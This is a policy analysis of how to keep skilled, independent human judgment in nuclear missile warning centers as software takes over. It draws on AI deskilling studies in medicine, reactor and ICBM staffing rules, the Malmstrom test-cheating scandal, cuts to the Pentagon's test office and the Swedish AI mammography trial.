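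Before their centers introduced the AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after each center's first 100 procedures with the AI in place, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

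Other causes could explain some of the drop in detection. The researchers did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, and they compared different months and somewhat different patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure hardly changed, although these were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill through using AI.

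In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, that did not find the same decline. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

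| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. This does not rule out a smaller loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not improved their detection rate either, so they may never have relied on it much. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a 2025 study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but it followed only six doctors.

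Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two main results may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any decline in skill might therefore disappear once people work without AI for a while. A hospital could switch the system off for a month to let skills recover, but a warning crew whose software fails during an alarm has three minutes before its first report. The crew is more like the Polish doctors, who usually had AI help but had to work without it that day.

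### Practice for an attack nobody has seen

Warning crews get plenty of practice with real launches but none with a real nuclear attack. They also learn from false alarms, which better software would make less frequent. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of practice thinking about the process in their normal work.

There were 147 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and early 1980, or about one every four days. If five crews took turns, each would have judged one about every 19 days. If software settled nine out of ten threats before anyone convened a conference, each crew would judge one about every six months, which is longer than the four months in which the pilots of 1971 lost much of their mental skill. Fewer false alarms would make nuclear war by mistake less likely, so nobody should keep them just for practice. But the center could save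 the sensor data from the alarms the software settled and use them as training cases with known answers.

Practicing for an attack requires simulated data, and in 1979 simulated data reached the live displays at NORAD. Recordings of real launches would be just as dangerous on those displays. Drills should take place in a room with no electronic connection to the warning system, on equipment that cannot send messages to any command post. Staff could carry recordings into the room on storage devices that are never returned to the warning system. Participants should be off duty so that the live crew stays at full strength.

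The live software should also always stay on during "machine-off" practice. In the training room, the displays can hide its conclusions. On shift, an extra analyst can make the random unaided readings of live data described earlier. These keep people used to looking at ordinary data, but they cannot show whether anyone would recognize an attack.

### A drill requirement

A workable rule would have to be specific enough for an outsider to check. The numbers below are a starting point, because no published study of warning crews appears to establish the right ones.

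| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | Everyone who can enter or change a confidence rating, including commanders |
| How often | One two-hour session a month |
| What they do | Judge ten unfamiliar cases, with three minutes for each first rating |
| What the system records | The rating, the reason, and which sensor data the person opened before deciding |
| If someone falls behind | Nobody works a shift as a qualified analyst after 90 days without a session |
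| Who inspects | An office outside the command that runs the center |

The cases should exercise both diagnosis and readiness. Some could start with the software running normally, then lose it without warning. Others could include a dead sensor, a stray test message, an ordinary satellite launch or an attack that the software has missed. Trainers should keep the mix unpredictable, because if every drill contained an attack, crews would learn to expect one only in training and to rule it out on duty.

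Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers made it fail more often to keep them alert. Drills on separate equipment reduce that risk, but trainers should still tell crews that the software fails far more often in drills than in service. Bainbridge also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. For a warning crew, the most useful strategy is probably to compare any alarm with data that reached the center by another route.

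Scoring should cover that habit as well as the final answer, because an analyst can guess correctly without checking anything. It should also count false reports of an attack separately from missed attacks.

One month's score is a poor measure of a person's skill. An analyst who is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time, so three or four people in a group of 50 would seem to do badly by chance in a typical month. The group's 500 answers are a much better measure of its overall skill, and if the cases stayed equally hard, they would probably reveal a fall from 90% to 85% within a month or two. Inspectors should use the scores to judge the center's training, and use an individual's results only to decide who needs more practice. Heavy penalties for individual mistakes would also give people a reason to cheat, as Air Force missile officers did on their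 proficiency tests.

The FAA's objection to quotas without evidence applies to monthly drills too. Pilots lost mental skills within four months, and the Polish doctors' detection rate had fallen within about three months of their first regular use of AI, so drills once or twice a year would probably be too rare. A center could test whether monthly drills work better than quarterly ones by randomly assigning half its analysts to each schedule and giving everyone the same new cases each quarter. With 25 people in each group, a year of results could reveal a difference of roughly five percentage points between the groups. If no such difference appeared, the center could save time by holding drills quarterly.

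Two hours a month is only a little over 1% of a full-time job. Writing good cases would take more work, because people who know the sensors would have to prepare ten new ones each month.

The 90-day limit would help enforce the rule, because a commander who canceled drills to save time would soon run short of people allowed to work. Under a similar limit in aviation, pilots who have not kept up their instrument flying for six months may no longer fly under instrument rules.

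Inspectors would have to check the quality of the drills as well as attendance. The Defense Department's inspector general could do this with staff cleared to see the cases, and the GAO, which reviewed NORAD's warning system in the 1980s, could audit the results periodically. The inspectors should supply some of the cases, attend some sessions unannounced, and take completion rates and scores directly from the training system's records. Each year they should send those figures, and the number of analysts who worked a shift after their 90 days had run out, to the secretary of defense and the armed services committees, in classified form if necessary.

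## What do minimum staffing rules protect?

If a rule only keeps out-of-practice analysts off duty, a commander who is short of qualified people can still run the shift with fewer of them. A staffing floor prevents this by setting a minimum number of qualified people who must be on duty. It also protects the posts, since anyone who wants to cut them to save money has to change the rule first.

Meeting a staffing minimum takes more people than the number in the rule suggests. The earlier minimum of 13 people for a parallel cell of three assumed 4.2 people for each post, each working 40 hours a week with no absences. If leave, illness and training take up a fifth of their time, each person is available for only 32 of those hours, so each post needs 5.25 people and the cell needs about 16.

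Those 16 people have 512 available hours a week to cover 504, so the cell has almost no slack. If three of them leave and aren't replaced, the other 13 must work more than 48 hours a week to fill the seats and still get their leave and training. Sudden absences also cause gaps. If each of the three people due on an eight-hour shift has a 2% chance of not turning up, about one shift in 17 will start below the floor, which is more than one a week. The center could pay a fourth person to be on call. Making someone from the previous shift stay on would be cheaper, but the center would then be relying on a tired analyst to meet the floor.

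### Reactor control rooms

American reactors have had detailed minimum staffing requirements since the early 1980s. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a licensed senior operator in the control room at all times, except in cold shutdown, when the reactor is off and has cooled down. The shift supervisor also had to be free to walk around the plant, so each site needed at least two senior operators. By 1982 most plants had accepted the new staffing numbers as conditions of their licenses, but the NRC wanted a rule that also bound reactors licensed before the accident. It published that rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), in July 1983.

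A table in the rule sets the minimum number of operators according to how many reactors and control rooms a site has and how many reactors are running. A site with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two other operators on every shift. At 5.25 people per post, filling those four posts takes 21 people.

The table covers only licensed operators. The NRC notes that the table sets no minimum for other staff, although separate rules cover some of them, such as fire brigades. One plant's table, in NRC files, includes some unlicensed posts and restricts who can fill them. A senior operator may take an operator's place, and a suitably qualified operator may fill an unlicensed post, but the total number of people must stay the same, so the plant cannot meet its minimum by counting one person twice.

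Plants can ask the NRC for exemptions from minimum staffing rules, and the agency has published *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator* for judging these requests. NuScale's approved plan for three operators to run up to 12 reactors relies on such an exemption. Under Part 53, the newer licensing rule, the NRC reviews whether a plant's proposed staffing suits its design and operators' workload.

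Setting minimum staffing by workload would be risky for a warning center, though it makes sense for a simple reactor. As software takes over more of the tracking, each analyst has less to do, and a workload study would show that the center could manage with fewer analysts. A second analyst who reaches the same answer as the first adds nothing to the measured output, even though the center needs that person in case the first is wrong.

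When too few operators turn up, a reactor can also shut down, and the rule then requires fewer of them, but a warning center has to keep watching even when it is short-staffed.

### Two officers underground

The land-based missile force has the best-known minimum staffing rule in the American nuclear forces. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), the Air Force has 45 underground launch control centers, each with two officers on 24-hour alert who control ten launch silos. At any moment, 90 officers are on duty. *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (Jean, 2025) found two-person teams still working with equipment "old enough to be in a museum". These officers carry out launch orders and do not assess warnings, but their history shows what such a rule can and cannot guarantee.

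When two officers are on duty, often only one is awake. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *90 @ Nite* describes crews dividing each alert into a day shift and a night shift so that one officer can rest while the other works. This is reasonable for launch crews, because an order would wake the sleeping officer and neither officer can launch alone. But a warning center with the same two-person minimum and the same shifts would have only one person judging the evidence at night.

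The alert is also only part of the working day. Officers at one squadron drove for one to two hours to reach their post and spent another hour taking over from the previous crew. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, says officers typically stand six to eight alerts a month. A veteran whose memories were recorded by the National Park Service described an older system of 40-hour alerts, in which officers alternated between the capsule and the rooms above it. Their final shift was at night, and from some sites they then had a three-hour drive home.

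The Air Force later tried 72-hour tours with three people, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported would save about two million miles of driving and nearly $400,000 a year. It then returned to two-person, 24-hour alerts. In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *72 vs 24 alerts that change the world*, a captain expected the change to give each commander a regular deputy, because crews had traveled with different people more often on the three-person tours. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the base sent four people to each site for up to two weeks. All these schedules could keep two officers on duty, but they differed in how much the officers slept and how well they knew each other.

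### Who watches the sensors?

The minimum crew size of an American missile warning center does not appear to be public. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists four kinds of trainee for the SBIRS satellites: systems crew chiefs, mission managers, mission crew chiefs and commanders. It does not say how many people work a shift. Reservists provided a full crew for satellite warning in January 2017, and the photo caption in Deatherage's *Reservists pilot multi-billion dollar spacecraft solo for first time in decade* lists at least 16 people, but some of them may not have been at the consoles.

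More is public about how many posts the military has cut. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared Systems (SBIRS) Mission Control Station (MCS)* describes a ground station that opened in Colorado in December 2001. It replaced three centers for strategic missile warning, two of them overseas, and a fourth that warned troops of shorter-range missiles. The merger reduced the staff needed by more than 900 people, or 58%. If both figures use the same starting point, the total fell from about 1,550 to about 650. Many of those posts were probably in maintenance, security and support. The U.S. Space Force's *New SBIRS Block 10 ground system achieves operational acceptance* (2016) describes a further merger, which moved satellite ground systems from three locations to one and a backup and also brought a "significant reduction in manpower requirements".

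One aim of the 2001 merger was to give commanders "a single, unambiguous report". A commander under attack has good reason to want that, but fewer centers means fewer crews who might notice a problem the others miss. A staffing minimum for each center would not have prevented this, because it would have disappeared along with the center. To protect separate judgments, a rule would also have to set a minimum number of teams and require them to work in different places.

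The remaining crews have become much busier. Shafran (2026), in *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony*, reports that the center inside Cheyenne Mountain handled more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches during its outgoing commander's tenure of about two years, amid a 76% surge in operations. That averages roughly ten missile events a day. They included the exchanges between India and Pakistan in May 2025, for which the center gave the first notification. Shafran does not say whether the crews grew. If minimum staffing stays the same while events multiply, each event gets less attention, especially in a salvo, when many arrive at once.

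Haugen (2016), in *The Decennial of Air Force Space Command's Only Ground Based Missile Warning*, writes that radar crews have 60 seconds to detect and assess a possible attack and report it to Cheyenne Mountain. They cannot call in extra people after an alarm begins, so whoever is already at the console has to make that judgment.

Haugen wrote about the radar station at Clear, Alaska, where six active-duty Americans and two Canadians served one-year tours alongside members of the Alaska Air National Guard. The Guard crews averaged five years' experience at this work, more than at any other ground radar unit. If people on one-year tours arrive at regular intervals, they have on average only six months' experience at the site. Crews that meet the same staffing minimum could therefore differ greatly in experience. Haugen, a Guard captain, recommended copying the arrangement elsewhere, but his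 comparison of experience does not show that the Guard crews made fewer mistakes.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

In 2013 Air Force criminal investigators were looking into possible drug use by several officers, including three launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. They found test material on the officers' phones. The fullest official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), describes four officers at the center of a ring that shared answers by text message and photograph. The phones contained evidence of possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013, and one message included a photograph of a classified answer. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that investigators thought the cheating might never have been discovered without the drug inquiry.

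Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). On January 16, 2014, news reports said that 34 of them might have cheated. Two weeks later, 92 were under suspicion, and by late March the number was 100, or about half. A team under Lieutenant General Mike Holmes reviewed 88 cases and found evidence of misconduct in 79, according to Breaking Defense's *UPDATED*.

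| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

Dozens of people knew, but nobody spoke up. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said that events could have been very different if one person had.

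The officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, but they felt pressure to score 100% every time, and in some cases commanders based promotions on the scores alone. Many officers wanted to become instructors, which the journalist Tom Bowman said required "absolute perfection on these tests" (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2014).

That was unreasonable. An officer who had a 99% chance of answering each question correctly would almost never fail a test, but he would get all 90 questions in a month right only about 40% of the time, and his chance of a perfect year would be about one in 50,000. Even with a 99.9% chance per question, he would have a perfect year only about one time in three. Commanders who rewarded long runs of perfect scores were therefore likely to reward officers who had help.

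Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led Global Strike Command, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. This is plausible, but the cheating had made the test scores worthless as evidence. In January STRATCOM's commander ordered the entire land-based missile force to take a new test.

Besides the test, investigators blamed commanders' attempts to eliminate all human error by directing daily operations themselves and by constant testing and inspection. Officers thought any mistake could end their careers, so they hid weaknesses that training could have corrected. Lieutenants and captains would telephone a squadron commander before making decisions that were theirs to make. James had also found spotty morale at all the missile bases. The investigators' report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, said that senior officers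 demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" efforts to help crew members who might fall short.

The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom and accepted the wing commander's resignation. It said they had failed to supervise their crews, which seems to conflict with the finding of micromanagement. Wilson replied that a commander should know what is going on without directing everyone's actions. Commanders had watched test results and routine decisions so closely that they did not notice how half the officers were getting their scores.

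Wilson said there was no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases. Reporters doubted this because investigators had questioned crews there but had not examined their phones, and phones had exposed the cheating ring at Malmstrom. The finding shows only that nobody at the other bases admitted to cheating.

Throughout the scandal, the Air Force kept its launch centers staffed. Malmstrom's 15 centers each needed two officers a day, or about 900 alerts in a 30-day month. With half the officers under investigation, the rest would each have had to stand nine or ten alerts a month, so the Air Force brought in crews from its other missile bases. It had also met the staffing minimum during the two years of cheating, so an inspector who counted only the people on duty would have found nothing wrong.

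### Did the reforms last?

The nuclear mission had been in trouble for years. In August 2007 an Air Force bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing what they were carrying. The Air Force's civilian and military heads lost their jobs the next year, and the service put its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under a new command. In 2013 it stripped 17 missile officers of launch authority and fired the general in charge of the missile force. At the March 2014 briefing, one reporter said people at the bases took slow repairs as a sign that few others cared about the mission.

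Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, ordered two reviews. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), a Pentagon official and an admiral led the internal one, which covered subjects including personnel, training, testing and investment. A retired general and a retired admiral led the independent review, which took 90 days. The Department of Defense (2014) released the independent team's report, which drew on visits to all the Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States. The reviewers found long-standing problems with leadership, morale and investment, and found senior officials who did not know about them.

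The Air Force had already begun reforms. It made the monthly tests pass-fail and planned to evaluate officers on a 17-month cycle, with written tests, a simulator session and observation on alert. A working group collected nearly 2,000 surveys and interviewed 835 people, and helped produce almost 400 proposed actions. Wilson's staff considered incentives ranging from a new badge to extra pay. The Air Force found $19 million for improvements in 2014 and requested $455 million for 2015, mostly for equipment and helicopters. After the two reviews, the Pentagon planned to spend several billion dollars more over five years, according to CBRNE Central.

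By May 2021, the Pentagon had completed 165 of the 247 actions it had drawn from the reviews, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021). The auditors were less confident in how the Pentagon measured results. For many of the recommendations, officials had relied on morale surveys with missing data, entry errors and low response rates. The senior group that Hagel created to oversee the reforms had disbanded that January. Its replacement had no defined responsibilities, and the Pentagon had not decided how to monitor the long-standing problems.

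GAO also followed up a 2015 review of NC3, which had found a lack of institutional training and personnel management programs. By 2021 the Pentagon had closed eight of the review's 13 recommendations. Officials proposed closing four more because they had set up processes to keep working on the problems, though they acknowledged that they had not solved all of them. A recommendation can therefore be closed once someone is assigned to fix the problem, even if it has not yet been fixed.

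The audit showed that posts could stay empty years after a reform program began. In 2021, the Air Force's nuclear security forces had 4,636 funded positions and another 527 that were unfilled, or about one in ten. The audit did not test whether launch crews had become more honest or better at their work.

### Crews for two missiles

The next strain on missile crews will come from Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III. The Air Force must operate both missiles during the transition, and officers will specialize in one or the other. In January 2025, the Air Force estimated that it would need 19% more launch officers in 2028, when demand for them peaks. If each of its three missile wings still has about 190 launch officers, that is roughly 110 more people. It also expected to need 10% more maintenance staff and 5% more security staff when demand for each group peaks.

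Those dates are now uncertain. The Pentagon put the transition on hold while it restructured the program, and by April 2025 there was no new schedule. In 2026 GAO reported that the Minuteman III might have to operate through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Planners had discussed using reservists, but Air Force headquarters knew of no plan to request reservists from outside Global Strike Command.

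A warning center faces a similar problem whenever it replaces its software. If it runs the old and new systems side by side, it needs people who understand each of them, and the experienced staff also have to train the rest. A minimum based on normal operations would be too low when the center knew least about how its software might fail. The rule should set a higher minimum for the transition, and the center should start training people well before it needs them.

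### What the rule should specify besides a number

The rule should count only people with a current qualification, including the monthly unaided practice. The center should not be able to lower that standard to fill its seats. The Missile Warning Center recently eliminated a 17-year-old qualification program, which Shafran presents as modernization. The change may well have been an improvement, but an outside office should approve such changes, because a command that decides who is qualified can meet almost any minimum. A command also needs enough places on training courses. Haugen found that a shortage of places delayed qualification for Guard members at Clear.

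Each person counted toward the minimum should also be awake and rested. According to guidance from NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, federal rules limit the hours of certain reactor workers, including operators and some members of the minimum emergency crew. The rules also cover fatigue assessments and let workers declare themselves too tired to work. A warning center needs similar limits so that it cannot fill an empty seat by repeatedly keeping the previous shift on duty.

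Everyone counted toward the staffing minimum should have the authority to make a judgment. According to Willoughby's *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center*, staff at the center watch the systems around the clock and relay warning data, but do not make decisions based on it. Their work is essential, but a center could double their number without adding an assessment. To keep judgment dispersed, the minimum should count only people who enter their own confidence rating, which no commander can change. They should also be able to do so without calling a superior first, as the junior missile officers had learned to do.

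Good people need a reason to take these posts and stay in them. Analysts should be able to earn promotion while still working at the console, because Haugen found that officers who stayed at Clear for years had trouble advancing. Promotion should depend on years of sound work, which includes reporting one's own mistakes, and never on a perfect test record. Extra pay may help fill the posts, but it will not persuade an ambitious officer to admit an error that the next promotion board will count against him.

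The rule also has to cover times when staffing at the center falls below the minimum. It could require the senior officer to tell the other command posts at once which position is unfilled, and a backup center to take over that position's assessment until someone qualified arrives. If an alarm came in the meantime, the conference would know it was hearing from two analysts instead of three.

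## What makes a human check survive budget cuts?

A third analyst costs money every year, and in almost every year two analysts would have reached the same answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that abolishing a parallel cell raises the annual chance of a catastrophic mistake from one in 1,000 to one in 500. A commander who abolishes the cell at the start of a two-year tour has a 99.6% chance of leaving before any such mistake happens, and the savings appear in the first year's accounts.

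The commander's successors can also mistake the quiet years after the cut for evidence that it was safe. Ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of that, because the probability of such a decade would be 98% without the cell and 99% with it.

A visible failure can temporarily reverse the pressure to cut budgets. NORAD could not get money for a separate test facility until test data had appeared on live displays.

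### Rasmussen's drift model

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error, described this pressure in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, an organization works within three limits: it fails financially if it spends too much, its staff cannot cope if it asks too much of them, and it has an accident if it cuts too many precautions. Managers look for savings and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both move the organization away from the first two limits and toward the accident limit, which is the hardest to see.

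Rasmussen thought systems with several layers of protection were especially prone to this drift, because removing one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. A parallel cell is one such layer. The main crew is usually right, so nobody would notice a difference at first if the cell closed.

Researchers have tested the model mostly by fitting it to accidents. Vicente and Christoffersen (2006), for example, compared it with the public inquiry into contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, which killed seven people in 2000, and found that the events matched its predictions. But a study that starts from an accident will nearly always find some neglected precaution. A stronger test would follow many organizations under similar budget pressure, including those that stayed safe, and measure their precautions before anyone knew the outcome. The model also gives no way to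 predict how fast an organization will drift or to locate the limit of safe operation.

Rasmussen's model still usefully describes the pressure. The nurses who told each other the dose before a double check were saving effort, as he would expect. But a budget officer cannot use the model to determine which checks are necessary, and some are a waste.

### Five forms of protection

Whether a human check lasts depends partly on who can remove it and how hard that is. The table lists the forms a check can take, from the one that should be easiest to remove to the one that should be hardest.

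| Protection | Example | How it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | Cold War watch teams learning Soviet routines | People stop doing it |
| Agency policy | An independent advisor on each reactor shift | The agency changes its policy, as the NRC did in 1985 |
| License condition | Minimum crews in reactor control rooms | The regulator grants an exemption |
| Statute | The Pentagon's operational test office | The office keeps its duties but loses staff |
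| Separation built into equipment | Satellite data sent directly to several command posts | The next modernization merges the systems |

Separate equipment is the last safeguard to go because someone has to design, pay for and install a connection between the two systems, whereas a manager can end a custom by doing nothing. But the protection lasts only until the equipment is replaced, and the Colorado ground station that opened in 2001 replaced several warning centers at once. A separate data line also needs someone to read it, and equipment can keep the evidence independent even as the number of people judging it falls to one.

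A license condition is less formal than a statute but can protect a post better. The reactor rule sets the number of operators for each shift, an outside regulator checks that plants comply, and a plant that wants fewer operators has to apply and justify the change. No comparable regulator licenses missile warning centers. The military writes their rules, pays for their staff and judges whether they comply, so the strongest outside protection is an act of Congress.

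### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work. The office approves test plans and reports results for the largest programs. On paper, it is better protected than most human checks in government. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that, by law, no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval.

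On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end all contractor support within seven days. In his memo, reported in Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He promised that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year at an office that cost about $377 million, and said it would continue to comply with the law.

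Unnamed sources gave another reason in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). They said senior leaders were angry that the office had decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. Both explanations could be true, since the sources also described long-standing friction between the office and the military services.

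Published figures for the office's original size range from 82 civilians to 126 authorized civilian positions, perhaps because some are counts of people and others are counts of posts. The figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and the totals are sums of the numbers in its list.

| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space and strategic systems | 14 | 3 | 9 |
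| Land systems | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programs the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office had about three programs per civilian position before the staff cut and nearly four in January 2026, but it would have had almost six if the number of programs had stayed the same. Some programs left the oversight list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. A law that fixes an office's duties offers less protection if the office can narrow its work to fit its staff.

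The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to oversee, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed it. The office's deputy directors had ranked roughly level with two-star generals. Lower-ranking civil servants who assessed individual programs and supervised nobody took over the deputies' roles on top of their own, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, though it identified no weapon that had reached them with a fault the office had missed. As with cuts to a warning cell, the harm may take years to appear or may never appear.

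Congress responded in several ways:

- Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the office to do its job.
- Appropriators told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. It had not done so by May 2026.
- The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the GAO audit.
- In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 numbered requests for information, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). They argued that the audit showed he was not meeting section 904.

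By then the office had also taken its annual reports off its public website. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the law requires the office to publish them, but an official said adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from them. The concern is plausible, but some of the reports had been public for years, and removing them makes it harder for outsiders to see what the smaller office no longer checks.

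A broader law forbids the secretary to reduce the civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects, but it did not prevent the cuts either. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and that GAO found it had not evaluated the effects.

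The statute did help. The office still exists and has recovered 15 of the civilian positions it had lost, and the statute lists specific duties that Congress can ask about. An office created by memo could have been closed the same week. But the law set no minimum staff, and section 904 lets the secretary judge how much is enough. A law requiring "sufficient" analysts for a warning cell would have the same weakness.

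### Removing the second radiologist

In Sweden, researchers tested the removal of a human check before hospitals widely adopted the change. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's breast screening program, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading of their breast scans or to reading with AI (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or above, but radiologists were supposed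 to read each scan before turning the marks on. This rule provided only partial re-derivation, because radiologists could see the risk score from the start.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
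| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading, yet they found more cancers. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. They include cancers that the readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method only if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in these cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

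This is good evidence for reducing the second reading in a program like Sweden's. It does not support removing people altogether, since a radiologist still read every scan. The trial compared one reader with AI to two without it, so it cannot show how many more cancers two readers with AI would have found. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

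The old arrangement, ordinary double reading, was also still available as a backup, and it was used for 342 women whose scans got no AI analysis because of software failures. A hospital that adopts the method and then lets its spare radiologists go may have nobody to do the backup readings. Many Swedish regions have already begun using the method, according to Lund University.

### Why nuclear warning cannot run that trial

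The Swedish researchers could count failures because they learned within about two years that 93 women in the trial had developed interval cancers even with double reading. American warning centers have no real nuclear attacks to count, and nobody could accept a trial in which one group's failure might be a nuclear war.

A long safe record is a poor substitute for a trial. By a standard rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 1,000 years takes about 3,000 years without one. Alarms are more common but still too rare. At the 1979–80 rate of about 98 possible threats a year, a center would need more than 1,000 years to collect as many cases as the Swedish trial, and the missiles and software would both change in that time.

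Ordinary launches are much more common. The center in Cheyenne Mountain handled more than 7,700 missile events in about two years, and it could randomly assign future launches to either one team or two. The trial would be worth running because analysts soon learn what each missile was and where it landed, so they could check whether a second team catches mistakes in identifying launches. It could not show whether a second team would catch a false attack during a crisis.

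This makes the available evidence lopsided. Someone who wants to cut the second team can collect thousands of launches in which it changed nothing, while its defenders can never produce the one case it exists for. Neither side can offer full proof, so whichever has the burden of proof will lose. In Sweden, by contrast, those who wanted fewer readings had to show that patients would be no worse off, and they could.

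The burden of proof should fall on those who want to remove the check, because the posts cost little compared with the possible harm. A fair objection is that this rule could protect useless posts forever. The same kind of faulty-software drill that could decide a warning advisor's future would address this by showing whether crews catch as many faults without the second team. The drills would provide weaker evidence than the Swedish trial, but they would provide it before the cut.

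### What the defense acts count

Congress's statements on AI in nuclear command mostly concern the decision to use the weapons. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes this as a direction that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control, but the section's wording is weaker. It uses "should", and its title, recorded in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, includes the phrase "Sense of Congress", a form that normally states an opinion without creating an enforceable duty.

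It also leaves attack assessment open to automation. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while keeping human judgment over the use of the weapons. A center could replace all but one of its analysts with software without obviously conflicting with the policy.

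The fiscal 2026 act added general provisions on military AI. The Institute for Law & AI lists a steering committee on future AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. These may improve the software that warning centers buy, but they do not set a minimum number of people to judge its output or fund those positions.

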